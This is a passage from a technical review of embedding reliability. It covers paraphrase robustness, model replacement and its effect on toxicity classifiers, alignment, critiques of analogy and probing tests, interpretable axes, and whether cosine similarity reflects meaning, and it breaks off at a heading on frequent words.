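Further training can make up for some of the instability. In a test by Wendlandt and colleagues, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on was 85.0 percent accurate with fixed word2vec vectors and 95.5 percent accurate when it could adjust them. It generally changed the vectors of unstable words the most. Leszczynski and colleagues likewise found much less disagreement between classifiers that could adjust their vectors.

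### Rewording the text

A trained text-embedding model gives the same sentence practically the same embedding every time, but its performance can change when the same content is worded differently. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, measured this for 16 openly available models. They used 32 existing test sets, which cover tasks such as search, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. They had a language model, Gemma 3, rewrite each text in eight ways, including paraphrasing it, making it more or less formal, shortening it, expanding it and translating it.

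On the English test sets, the models' scores fell by 8.4 points on average. Much of that drop came from the translations, which are an unreasonable test for a model that only has to handle English. Without them, the average drop was 4.6 points. On the multilingual test sets, the drop was about 2 points with translations and 2.7 without.

The larger drop in English doesn't seem to come from models having trained on the English test sets and doing well on the familiar wording. When Frank and Afli kept only the combinations of model and test set in which, according to the benchmark's records, the model hadn't trained on the test set, the drops were almost unchanged, at 8.8 and 2.1 points. In three families of models, the larger versions scored higher on both the original and the rewritten English texts, but the gap between the two mostly stayed at around five points.

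The rewriting also moved NV-Embed-v2 from first place to fourth on the English tests. To compare whole rankings, Frank and Afli used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.555 on the English test sets. If there were no ties, about 12 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models tested, or 22 percent, swapped places. For changes of wording and style alone, tau was 0.742, which corresponds to about seven pairs. Repeating the rewriting with different random choices changed the rankings less than the rewriting itself did, so chance isn't the main cause.

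This assumes that the original answers are still correct for the rewritten texts. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, the embedding should change too. Human raters gave a sample of the English rewrites an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality, which included keeping the meaning. In a smaller check, people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, before and after paraphrasing. The two ratings were within a point of each other in 88 percent of cases, but the average difference was 0.65, so real changes in meaning probably explain some of the lost points, though they are unlikely to explain most of them. For most kinds of rewriting, the quality ratings were only weakly related to how far the embedding moved, and embeddings moved substantially even when people considered the rewrite faithful.

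### Replacing the model

Developers regularly replace an embedding model with a newer one, and other programs may depend on the old embeddings. This can go wrong even if both models agree perfectly about which texts are similar. Rotating an entire space changes the coordinates of every point but leaves all the angles alone. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(Qv)\cdot(Qw) = v \cdot w$$

Word2vec's training depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together makes no difference to it. Two runs could therefore produce exactly the same neighbours with completely different coordinates.

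Suppose an old model places toxic comments at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 1). A classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first and calls the comment toxic if the result is positive. It gets 1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones, so it classifies both correctly. A new model then produces the same space turned by 90 degrees, with toxic comments at (0, 1) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). The classifier now gets −1 for both, so it labels every toxic comment harmless.

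Replacing an embedding model can move the embeddings a long way. *IVF-TQ* (2026), a paper on search indexes, compared the embeddings that different models gave to the same passages. When the replacement was a larger model from the same family, the average cosine between the old and new embeddings was 0.51, an angle of about 59 degrees. With a model from another family, it was 0.24, or about 76 degrees. These angles include any arbitrary difference in orientation between the models' vector spaces, so they don't measure how differently the models represent meaning.

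In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the hidden states of a Qwen language model, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, fell from at least 85 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made most of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored confidence could easily miss the failure.

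Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused this as a shift of about 1 degree, which would be alarming if it were right. For their main kind of noise, it isn't. They add a random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. Together, these numbers form a vector of length

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$$

which is almost at right angles to the embedding and turns it by about 31 degrees. The figure of 1 degree does fit another version of the test, in which they add the same small vector to every embedding. But that shifts all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, which should hardly affect their order. It's therefore puzzling that Sahoo and colleagues report near-random results for this version too at its highest setting.

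Thirty-one degrees is less than the angles in *IVF-TQ*, so the size of the change is realistic, but Sahoo and colleagues warn that its form may not be. Independent noise destroys information in each embedding, whereas a new model may move all the embeddings in an orderly way that a program could reverse. Both could be equally bad for a classifier that nobody updates. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers with every model update and checking them on labelled examples, which would catch either problem.

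Some components are less affected when the embedding model is replaced. *IVF-TQ* also tested a compressed search index fitted to the old model's embeddings, using the larger model from the same family to embed the added passages and the queries. The index found 72 percent of the ten nearest passages. Refitting its compression to the new embeddings raised this only to 76 percent, so the outdated fit caused little of the loss.

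### What alignment and averaging can remove

If two spaces differ only in orientation, aligning them solves the problem completely. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings one space as close as possible to the other:

$$\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X - \tilde{X}R \rVert_F$$

Here the rows of $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ are the embeddings of the same words in the two spaces, and the expression measures the total distance between them. In the invented toxic-comment example, minimizing it would rotate the new space back by 90 degrees, and the old classifier would work again.

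Alignment can't make neighbours more stable, because rotating a space doesn't change the angles between its vectors. After aligning the three *New York Times* spaces, the stability of "international" would still be 40 percent. Alignment also can't repair a threshold based on cosine similarity. If a new model gave higher scores to all pairs, the cut-off that Oda and colleagues used for near-duplicate questions would remove too many questions, and rotating the embeddings wouldn't change that.

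Developers of search systems use a related method to postpone re-embedding all their documents. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) describes Drift-Adapter, which converts each query from the new model's space to the old one. It reportedly preserves 95 to 99 percent of the recall that re-embedding would give, which suggests that much of the difference between the models is orderly. But the documents keep their old embeddings, so any distinction that only the new model can make between two documents is lost. The paper concludes that reusing the old index only postpones re-embedding.

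Averaging over several training runs reduces random error. If the runs vary independently, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 20 runs has a random error about 4.5 times smaller than a single run. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosine similarities over several bootstrap samples, and found about 20 to be enough. Averaging similarities doesn't require aligning the spaces. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, averaged the vectors themselves, which only makes sense after alignment.

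The uncertainty about documents is harder to remove. Twenty samples from the same collection of court opinions can't contain an opinion that the collection lacks. With more samples the average becomes stable, but the spread between samples remains, and it shows roughly how much the result might have differed with another collection of similar opinions. A researcher should therefore report an interval along with the average. If "heroin" is closer to "marijuana" than "tobacco" is, but the difference is small compared with the spread, the order of the two words means little. The same is true of gender bias scores, which use the same cosines. Averaging also preserves whatever all the runs have in common. If the sports pages mostly mention marijuana in stories about drug tests, every run will place "marijuana" near "testing".

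Hamilton and colleagues trained word2vec on historical texts and concluded that rarer words change their meaning faster. Dubossarsky and colleagues objected that this pattern was an artefact of unstable vectors. Rettenmeier used averaged vectors to separate real changes in meaning from the artefacts, and still found the pattern.

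## Analogies and feature predictions as evidence of what the geometry encodes

Averaging over many training runs can make a direction stable without showing what it represents. As evidence that the geometry encodes meaning, researchers have relied on analogies and feature predictions. Arithmetic on word vectors completes analogies, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen, and a simple program can predict from a word's embedding the features that people list for the thing, such as "has wings" or "is edible". Other properties of the space can also raise scores on both tests, so a good score means little until it is compared with the score those properties would produce.

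### Barring the input words

Take the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" and call the four words $a$, $a^*$, $b$ and $b^*$. The usual scoring rule, known as 3CosAdd, picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the computed point:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos(x,\; a^* - a + b)$$

The answer counts as correct only if it is exactly $b^*$. Before searching, most programs remove $a$, $a^*$ and $b$ from the possible answers.

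Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without this exclusion rule, using word2vec vectors and a standard set of 19,544 analogies from 14 relations. The nearest word was $b$ in 93 percent of cases and $a^*$ in another 5 percent, so the typical answer in the example would be "king". The invented seat-belt table didn't need the rule, because "ship" scored 0.94 and the closest input word, "life jacket", only 0.75, but real vectors seldom place the correct answer ahead of the input words.

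People cite the analogies as evidence about the geometry, but the rule that excludes the question's own words, such as "king", as answers comes from the programmer. Linzen concedes that a person wouldn't answer "king" either. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which extends the test to whole sentences, reports scores with and without the rule.

The rule against repeating a word from the question can also remove the right answer. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what", the program can't answer "white", as Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) point out in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. In analogies about gender, the rule prevents the program from answering that women and men do the same job.

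### Finding the answer without the offset

With the input words gone, the program chooses among the other words near $b$, and $b^*$ is often one of the closest. It may therefore find the right answer even if the difference $a^* - a$, which researchers call the offset, contributes nothing. Linzen measured this by leaving out parts of the formula. The table gives overall accuracy for three word2vec spaces that differ in how many words on each side count as context. (The last two rows follow by subtraction from the margins he reports.)

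| Method | 2 words | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, $a^* - a + b$ | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Without $a$, so $a^* + b$ | 12% | 31% | 32% |
| Nearest neighbour of $b$ | 11% | 24% | 25% |

The full formula beat the shortcuts on every relation, so the offset contributes something, but the amount varied a great deal. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of the singular was right 70 percent of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45 percent of the time. The space with the two-word window had the lowest total score but the largest margin over the shortcuts, so ranking the spaces by total score would put the one with the most evidence for consistent offsets last.

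With the full formula and the exclusion rule, accuracy ranged from 13 percent on the worst relation to 90 percent on the best. It was low for currencies and adverbs and high for capitals and comparatives. Linzen also reversed the questions. If a consistent offset leads from cities to states, subtracting it should lead back. Accuracy on US cities and states fell from 69 to 17 percent, which is not too surprising because a state has many cities. But accuracy on well-known capitals and their countries also fell, from 90 to 53 percent, even though each country in that list has only one capital.

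These results weaken one of the hopes in Summers Stay's chapter. He expected a program to complete the analogy "seat belt is to car as life preserver is to..." with "boat". It might well do so, but it could find the word from the neighbours of "life preserver" alone, without representing that a seat belt protects people in a car.

Rogers and colleagues used the harder Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. With GloVe vectors and the exclusion rule, accuracy was 59 percent for inflections such as student and students, 26 percent for facts such as capitals, and 8 percent for derived words such as mad and madness. (The paper prints these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, evidently meaning fractions.) Accuracy fell as the distance between $b$ and $b^*$ grew, and word2vec showed the same pattern.

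Distance is only part of the explanation. Rogers and colleagues asked which word is to "marry" as "reacquire" is to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other verbs and their "re-" forms. Only "apply" and "reapply" gave "remarry". "Acquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" gave "betrothed", and most of the rest gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance between "marry" and "remarry" is the same in all ten questions, so the different answers must come from differences between the offsets. In some cases the wrong word ranked first by only 0.01 or 0.02 in cosine similarity.

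A trained method called LRCos did much better on the same vectors. It learns from examples what words for women have in common, then looks for a word in that class close to "king". It performed just as well without the exclusion rule. The vectors therefore contain information that the analogy formula doesn't retrieve. But LRCos needs the answers to form a recognisable class, so it can't find synonyms.

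### Regular offsets that still fail the test

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, argue that critics had run together two questions, whether the test is sound and whether the vectors contain regular offsets. They split the score into three parts. Writing $o_a$ for $a^* - a$ and $o_b$ for $b^* - b$, and leaving aside the lengths of the vectors,

$$\cos(b + o_a,\; b^*) \;\propto\; b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a \cdot o_b \;+\; o_a \cdot b$$

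The first term is how similar "king" and "queen" already are. Only the second depends on whether the step from man to woman points the same way as the step from king to queen. The third doesn't involve "queen". In Google's word2vec vectors, the first term was large compared with the others. The second was almost always smaller than the first, but its average was positive for every relation in BATS.

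The same algebra gives the condition for "queen" to beat "king" without the exclusion rule. If all the vectors have length 1, the margin is proportional to

$$(b + o_a)\cdot(b^* - b) = o_a \cdot o_b - (1 - b \cdot b^*)$$

Suppose man and woman are as similar to each other as king and queen are. Each offset then has a squared length of $2(1 - b \cdot b^*)$, and the margin is positive only when the angle between the two offsets is less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). Two offsets at 70 degrees would be a notable regularity in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the program would still return "king".

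Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. This contradicts Rogers and colleagues' suggestion that Linzen's result occurs because the offset is too short to move $b$ very far. The offset moves the point a long way, but in a direction where there are no words, so $b$ is still the nearest word.

Fournier and colleagues tested whether offsets are regular by comparing them with the offsets of mismatched pairs. If country names lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, the step from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the step from China to Paris, even though both pairs are wrong. Parallel offsets therefore show only that the two groups are separate. For each relation, they made 50 sets of shuffled pairs and calculated how reliably the angle between two offsets distinguished true pairs from shuffled ones. A score of 0.5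 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They conclude that several popular embeddings do encode regular relations, but that the separation between groups may explain part of the embeddings' success on analogies.

### Where the parallelograms come from

Word2vec's training doesn't mention analogies, so it's reasonable to ask why they appear at all. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, derive them from co-occurrence statistics. Their starting point is PMI, which word2vec approximately factorises. Suppose that "queen" and "man" occur independently of each other, both in general and near some context word $c$. Their PMI values with $c$ then add up to a single quantity:

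$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c) + \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c) = \log\frac{p(c \mid \text{queen},\text{man})}{p(c)}$$

The same holds for "king" and "woman". If passages that contain "queen" and "man" have the same surrounding words as passages that contain "king" and "woman", the two sums are equal for every $c$. Rearranging this equation gives the parallelogram.

Real words satisfy these conditions only roughly, so Allen and Hospedales keep track of the errors. Their result for the PMI table, with some terms combined, is

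$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{queen}} = \mathrm{PMI}_{\text{king}} - \mathrm{PMI}_{\text{man}} + \mathrm{PMI}_{\text{woman}} + \rho + \delta$$

Here $\rho$ measures how far the surroundings of the two pairs differ:

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p(c \mid \text{queen},\text{man})}{p(c \mid \text{king},\text{woman})}$$

The other error, $\delta$, comes from words that aren't independent. It can be small even when the words in each pair depend on each other, as long as the dependence is similarly strong in both pairs.

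The derivation assumes that any small group of words has some chance of occurring together, and that the context vectors contain no redundant dimensions. It also assumes that compressing the PMI table into a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves sums. Some compression methods preserve them exactly. Allen and Hospedales don't prove this assumption for word2vec, and justify it partly by the linear patterns observed in the vectors. That's slightly circular, because the theory is meant to explain those patterns.

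Allen and Hospedales define an analogy in terms of the surrounding words, so their theorem shows that analogies in this statistical sense produce parallelograms. It doesn't show that parallelograms come only from analogies, because the errors could be large and cancel out, or they could disappear when the table is compressed. They acknowledge that a near match between vectors doesn't prove that the corresponding words are interchangeable in text.

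Korchinski and colleagues model why words would have such statistics. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Suppose being royal makes "crown" ten times as likely to appear nearby, and being female halves that likelihood. Going from male to female then lowers the ratio from 10 to 5 for a royal word, but from 1 to 0.5 for a non-royal one. These differences are unequal, but the logarithm of the ratio falls by $\log 2$ in both cases. In the model, analogies are therefore exact for PMI, which is a logarithm, but hold for the raw ratios only under restrictive conditions.

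The pattern survives a lot of damage. It remained in simulations after Korchinski and colleagues added noise and kept only 15 percent of the possible words, which removed more than 97 percent of the table. They also took a table of counts from Wikipedia and erased the entries for directly related pairs, such as king with queen. Accuracy on the analogies hardly fell. The regularity must therefore come mostly from how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. (The formula they give for accuracy searches the whole vocabulary and has no exclusion rule, so their Wikipedia scores aren't directly comparable with the usual ones.)

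Korchinski and colleagues describe the model as a great simplification. It leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy. Independence is also a strong assumption. "Queen" is the name of a rock band as well as a female monarch, so it appears in contexts that being royal and female can't explain. The offsets for verbs with "re-" disagree even though the prefix nearly always means "again". Summers-Stay's failed analogy about red birds is a harder case, because newspapers hardly mention the attribute it depends on. Both theories explain how regular contexts would produce regular offsets, but whether the contexts for a particular relation are regular still has to be measured.

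### Predicting features that people listed

An alternative to looking for parallel directions is to ask people to list the properties of common things, then train a small model, called a probe, to predict the lists from embeddings. If the probe correctly predicts from the vector for "robin" that a robin has wings, it seems natural to conclude that the vector contains this fact.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, set out to use this method but ended up criticising it. They took the input embeddings of the language model BERT, before any of its layers had processed them, and used three sets of human data: the McRae list (541 concepts and 2,526 features), the Buchanan list (4,436 concepts and 3,981 features) and the Binder ratings (535 concepts scored on 62 scales). Their probes were a small neural network and a linear regression that compresses the data into a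 few dimensions.

They then repeated the exercise with features that should have been unpredictable. In one version they shuffled the features, which kept the table equally sparse, and in another they replaced the values with random numbers. They also gave the probe the true features as input to find the highest score the method could reach. The scores for McRae and Buchanan combine how many of the top ten predictions are correct with how many of the word's features those predictions cover. The scores for Binder are rank correlations.

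| Data | Real features | Ceiling | Shuffled features | Ceiling for shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' results, the real features scored two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones, and random numbers scored almost nothing, so the embeddings seem to contain information about the features. These scores don't support the paper's claims that the shuffled features scored nearly as well as the real ones and that randomised features gave very high results.

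The shuffled scores are still useful because they show how well a probe can do without that information. If some features remain more common than others after shuffling, a probe can do fairly well by predicting the most common ones for every word. For example, if 20 out of 200 things have wings, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90 percent of the time. Repeating the test with shuffled labels, called a control task, would also give about 90 percent and expose the problem. The number to report is therefore the difference between the two scores.

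In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced each thing's category with a random one, so that a dog might become a kind of vehicle, and left its other features alone. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they conclude that the probe is insensitive to meaning. But categories are only some of the features on the list. If they were one feature in ten, a probe that got every category wrong and predicted the other features as well as before would drop from 0.25 to about 0.23. To tell whether the probe is sensitive to the change, one would need its score on the categories alone.

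They also report high correlations when they replaced the ratings with differences in word length, though they give no figure. They treat word length as a nonsense feature. It isn't a property of dogs or hammers, but the embeddings could easily encode it, because BERT splits many long words into pieces and this experiment averaged the embeddings of those pieces. In that case the probe would have detected information that is really in the embeddings, and the only mistake would be to interpret that information as meaning.

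Even a large gap between a probe's scores on real and shuffled features doesn't show that the embeddings encode each feature separately. Birds have similar embeddings, and most birds have wings, can fly and lay eggs, so a probe that recognises birds can predict all three features without any separate information about wings. Shuffling the features across all the words breaks up this grouping and lowers the control score, and the resulting gap can be mistaken for evidence that the embeddings encode wings. A stricter control would shuffle features only among birds, as Fournier and colleagues shuffled capitals only among countries, and test whether the probe can still tell a penguin from a swallow. This distinction matters for foreseeing accidents, because a system that has grouped all kitchen tools together may predict "sharp" for both a knife and a wooden spoon.

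### Axes with readable names

Some researchers try to avoid probes by choosing axes that people can read directly. Word2vec leaves the orientation of its space arbitrary, and independent component analysis (ICA) takes advantage of this freedom. It computes new coordinates

$$s = R\,W\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding, $W$ rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, and $R$ is a rotation that makes the new coordinates as independent of each other as possible. In practice, this favours axes on which most words score near zero and a few score very high. A person can read the highest-scoring words and name the axis after them.

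ICA loses no information if it keeps all the axes, because the transformation can be reversed, but its rescaling can still change a word's neighbours. Keeping only the axes that have an obvious name discards information. The names are also guesses. An axis whose top three words are "ship", "harbour" and "sailor" might represent boats, the sea or a kind of novel, and these words aren't enough to tell which.

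Oda and colleagues instead name the dimensions first. Each dimension of their embeddings is a yes-or-no question, and its value is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the questions "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?", a sentence about a study on the benefits of exercise becomes (1, 0, 1). To write the questions, they sort a large collection of texts into clusters and show a language model examples from inside and outside each cluster. The model then proposes questions whose answer is yes for texts inside the cluster and no for those outside. They repeat this with progressively smaller clusters to get more specific questions.

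The table compares three levels of detail with the best conventional model for each task. Scores are out of 100. The conventional models' scores come from earlier work by Sun and colleagues (2025), so newer models may well do better.

| Embedding | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
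| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

With the full set of questions, the loss is about 8 percent on sentence similarity and 12 percent on clustering, but 46 percent on search. BM25, a keyword-matching formula that uses no embeddings, scores 43.2 on the search tests and beats all three versions. Search often depends on a particular name or number, which general questions about a text would probably miss.

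The labels are accurate in one respect. Any similarity score computed from these vectors depends only on the yes-or-no answers, so a reader can list the questions on which two texts agree, which nobody can do with an ordinary embedding. But the list may be very long, so Oda and colleagues replace specific questions with broader ones from the level above. They found that somewhat more than two thirds of the specific questions implied the broader one for many pairs of levels. In the remaining cases, the summary may claim more than the original answers support.

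The answers themselves are less transparent. To produce them, Oda and colleagues feed an ordinary embedding of the text into a separate small network for each question, trained on 100 texts labelled by a language model. Each readable dimension is therefore a probe on an unreadable embedding and has the weaknesses of other probes. For example, a network for "Is it about health?" might respond to the style of medical websites. The system performed best when it recorded "yes" for any probability of "yes" above 30 percent, so a recorded "yes" can mean that the network gave "no" a higher probability.

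Oda and colleagues measure readability by the number of questions a person has to check, but they don't test whether people agree with the answers. Their own example, which compares the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" with a passage of medical advice, suggests that people would sometimes disagree. The embeddings label both texts as likely to be used in academic settings or coursework.

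## Whether cosine similarity measures similarity of meaning

Ordinary embeddings, unlike the yes-or-no embeddings that Oda and colleagues built, give people only a score, usually the cosine, which they treat as a measure of similarity in meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that this score is arbitrary for some models. Two versions of a model can make exactly the same predictions but differ in which items they score as similar.

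### Stretching the axes

Steck and colleagues at Netflix studied recommender systems, which can give every user and film an embedding and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two. For example, a user at (3, 1) has a predicted score of 3 + 1 = 4 for a film at (1, 1) and 3 − 1 = 2 for a film at (1, −1). The two films' embeddings are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0.

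Now halve the user's first coordinate and double the second, and do the reverse for the films. The user moves to (1.5, 2) and the films to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The scores are still 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the system makes the same recommendations as before. But the cosine between the films is now

$$\frac{2 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{2^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{3.75}{4.25} \approx 0.88$$

Stretching the axes the other way by the same factors gives −0.88. In general, for a user $u$, an item $b$ and any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal,

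$$(Du)\cdot(D^{-1}b) = u \cdot b$$

Unlike a rotation, uneven stretching changes the angles. Comparing the films by dot product wouldn't help, because the dot product also changes, from 0 to 3.75. Only the dot products between users and films stay fixed.

Whether training leaves the axes free depends on a detail. Developers usually add a penalty on large numbers to stop a model from memorising its data, and Steck and colleagues compare two forms of it. Let $X$ be the table of which users chose which items, let $B$ hold the items' embeddings and let $XA$ hold the users'. With a joint penalty, training minimises

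$$\lVert X - XAB^{\top} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^{\top} \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $A$ and $B$ appear only as the product $AB^{\top}$, in which any stretching cancels out. With separate penalties, the last term becomes $\lambda(\lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2)$. In the film example, the squared lengths of the three embeddings add up to 14 before the stretching and 14.75 afterwards, so the two versions no longer tie. Steck and colleagues show that training with separate penalties has only one solution, apart from rotations.

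The joint penalty leaves cosines arbitrary. In an extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, one permitted stretching gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Developers still have a good reason to choose the joint penalty, because earlier experiments had found that it gives better predictions on new data. Separate penalties make cosines unique but not necessarily good, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they produce the best similarities.

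Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items. Each item belonged to one of five clusters, some items were more popular than others, and each user preferred some clusters. With 50-dimensional embeddings, three ways of stretching the joint-penalty solution, none of them extreme, produced very different patterns of item cosines, and separate penalties produced another. They show the patterns only as pictures beside the true clusters and don't score them, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

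"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" attributes arbitrary cosine similarities to the training objective, not to cosine similarity itself. One remedy it proposes is to train the model on cosines from the start. Another is to compare users by their full lists of predicted scores, which don't change when the embedding dimensions are stretched.

The same algebra applies to word2vec, whose loss depends only on dot products between target and context vectors. Doubling one coordinate of every target vector and halving it in every context vector would leave the loss unchanged. Yet word2vec's cosines agree fairly well with people's ratings of word similarity, so training must produce reasonable scales in practice.

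### Training on vectors of length 1

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (February 2026), a single-author note, replies that the freedom disappears if every item's embedding must have length 1 throughout training, because stretching the axes would break this rule. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training isn't enough. In the film example, it would leave the cosine at 0.88.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap. Suppose a stretching multiplies the square of each coordinate $b_i$ by $s_i$. An item with length 1 keeps that length only if

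$$\sum_i (s_i - 1)\, b_i^2 = 0$$

Bouhsine concludes that every item must then have a zero on every stretched axis. This doesn't follow, since positive and negative terms can cancel. At unit length, the two films are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, so their squared coordinates are all 0.5. Multiplying each film's first squared coordinate by 1.5 and its second by 0.5 keeps the squared length at 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, but changes the cosine between the films from 0 to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Adjusting the user's coordinates the opposite way keeps all the scores the same.

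The claim does hold for items in general position, meaning that their squared coordinates vary enough that no single stretching works for all of them. Adding a third film at (1, 0) would meet this condition, because the same stretching would change its squared length from 1 to 1.5. A real catalogue has thousands of items, so it easily meets the condition.

But the predictions also stay the same under changes that mix the axes, as long as the users' embeddings undergo the inverse change. In 50 dimensions, describing how such a change affects lengths and angles takes 1,275 numbers, and requiring an item to have length 1 fixes only one combination of them. Requiring all 1,000 items in the Netflix simulation to have length 1 would therefore not determine all 1,275 numbers.

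Cosine similarity is better justified for text-embedding models. Their contrastive loss is computed from cosines between texts, and usually the same network embeds both texts, so changing the angles generally changes the loss. Bouhsine lists sentence-transformers, a widely used family of these models, among the safe cases. He concedes that the criticism applies to recommender systems trained on dot products and to deep networks whose training doesn't fix the scale of the axes. The two sides disagree less than the title of the reply suggests, since Steck and colleagues had also recommended training on cosines and warned only against using the measure "blindly".

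Bouhsine goes further and claims that sentence-transformer scores reflect genuine semantic relationships, but his argument can't show this. A model trained on pairs such as "seat belt" and "car" would have a well-defined cosine that still ranks terms that share a topic above terms that share a function.

### The same freedom inside neural networks

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extended the argument to hidden states. If the next step of a network multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $D$

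$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

Cain made this change in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between its hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. The old and new lists of ten nearest neighbours had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.72, as did those from a small network trained on photographs. Two lists of ten with that coefficient share about 8.4 items, so about 16 percent of the neighbours changed, not about 28 percent as Cain concludes.

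*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an invertible change of coordinates can leave a language model's next-word probabilities unchanged, because these depend only on dot products. According to Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, the freedom to change coordinates depends on where in the model one reads the vector. To determine which tokens should influence each other, a model computes dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Any stretching of the queries can be undone in the keys, so the cosine between two queries has no fixed meaning. The same change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running hidden state that each layer adds to, so it is no objection to measuring cosines there.

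A trained network has only one set of coordinates. These arguments show that its predictions don't justify its cosines, but the cosines might still match human judgements of similarity.

### A few dimensions that dominate

Cosine similarity is often a poor measure of similarity of meaning for the hidden states of language models. These states tend to cluster in a few directions, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. This is called anisotropy, and researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between random words.

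Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split each cosine into the contributions of the individual dimensions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The table shows their results for two static spaces and for the most anisotropic layer of four language models, each with 768 dimensions.

| Model | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
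| word2vec | 0.13 | 3.1% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% |
| BERT | 0.51 | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76.3% |
| XLNet | 0.98 | 99.6% |

An invented example shows how one dimension can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding a third coordinate of 5 to both raises their cosine to 25/26, or about 0.96. If every word had the same large third coordinate, the scores would crowd together near 1 but could still separate similar words from dissimilar ones. A large coordinate that varies is worse because it can change which words seem most similar. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) have the same first two coordinates but a cosine of only 0.83, so (1, 0, 5) seems more similar to (0, 1, 5) than to (1, 0, 1).

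In real models, cosine similarity can depend mostly on dimensions that matter little to the model and have little to do with meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in the old ones, compared with 99.8 percent for word2vec. They then set each dimension to zero in turn to measure how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosines didn't dominate the predictions, and their values were strongly related to punctuation and to a word's position in the text.

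To repair this, they standardise each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The division stretches the axes, so it deliberately uses the freedom that Steck and colleagues warned about. The cosines then agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity. Cain discusses a stronger version called whitening, which makes the hidden states vary equally in every direction, and describes it as a choice of coordinates.

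*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) tried another correction on 128 random entries from the database Wikidata. In several language models, a shared direction made unrelated entries look similar, and a different formula for the angle brought the typical pair back to about 90 degrees. But random vectors would be about 90 degrees apart too, so a good correction must also keep related entries close together.

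### Frequent words

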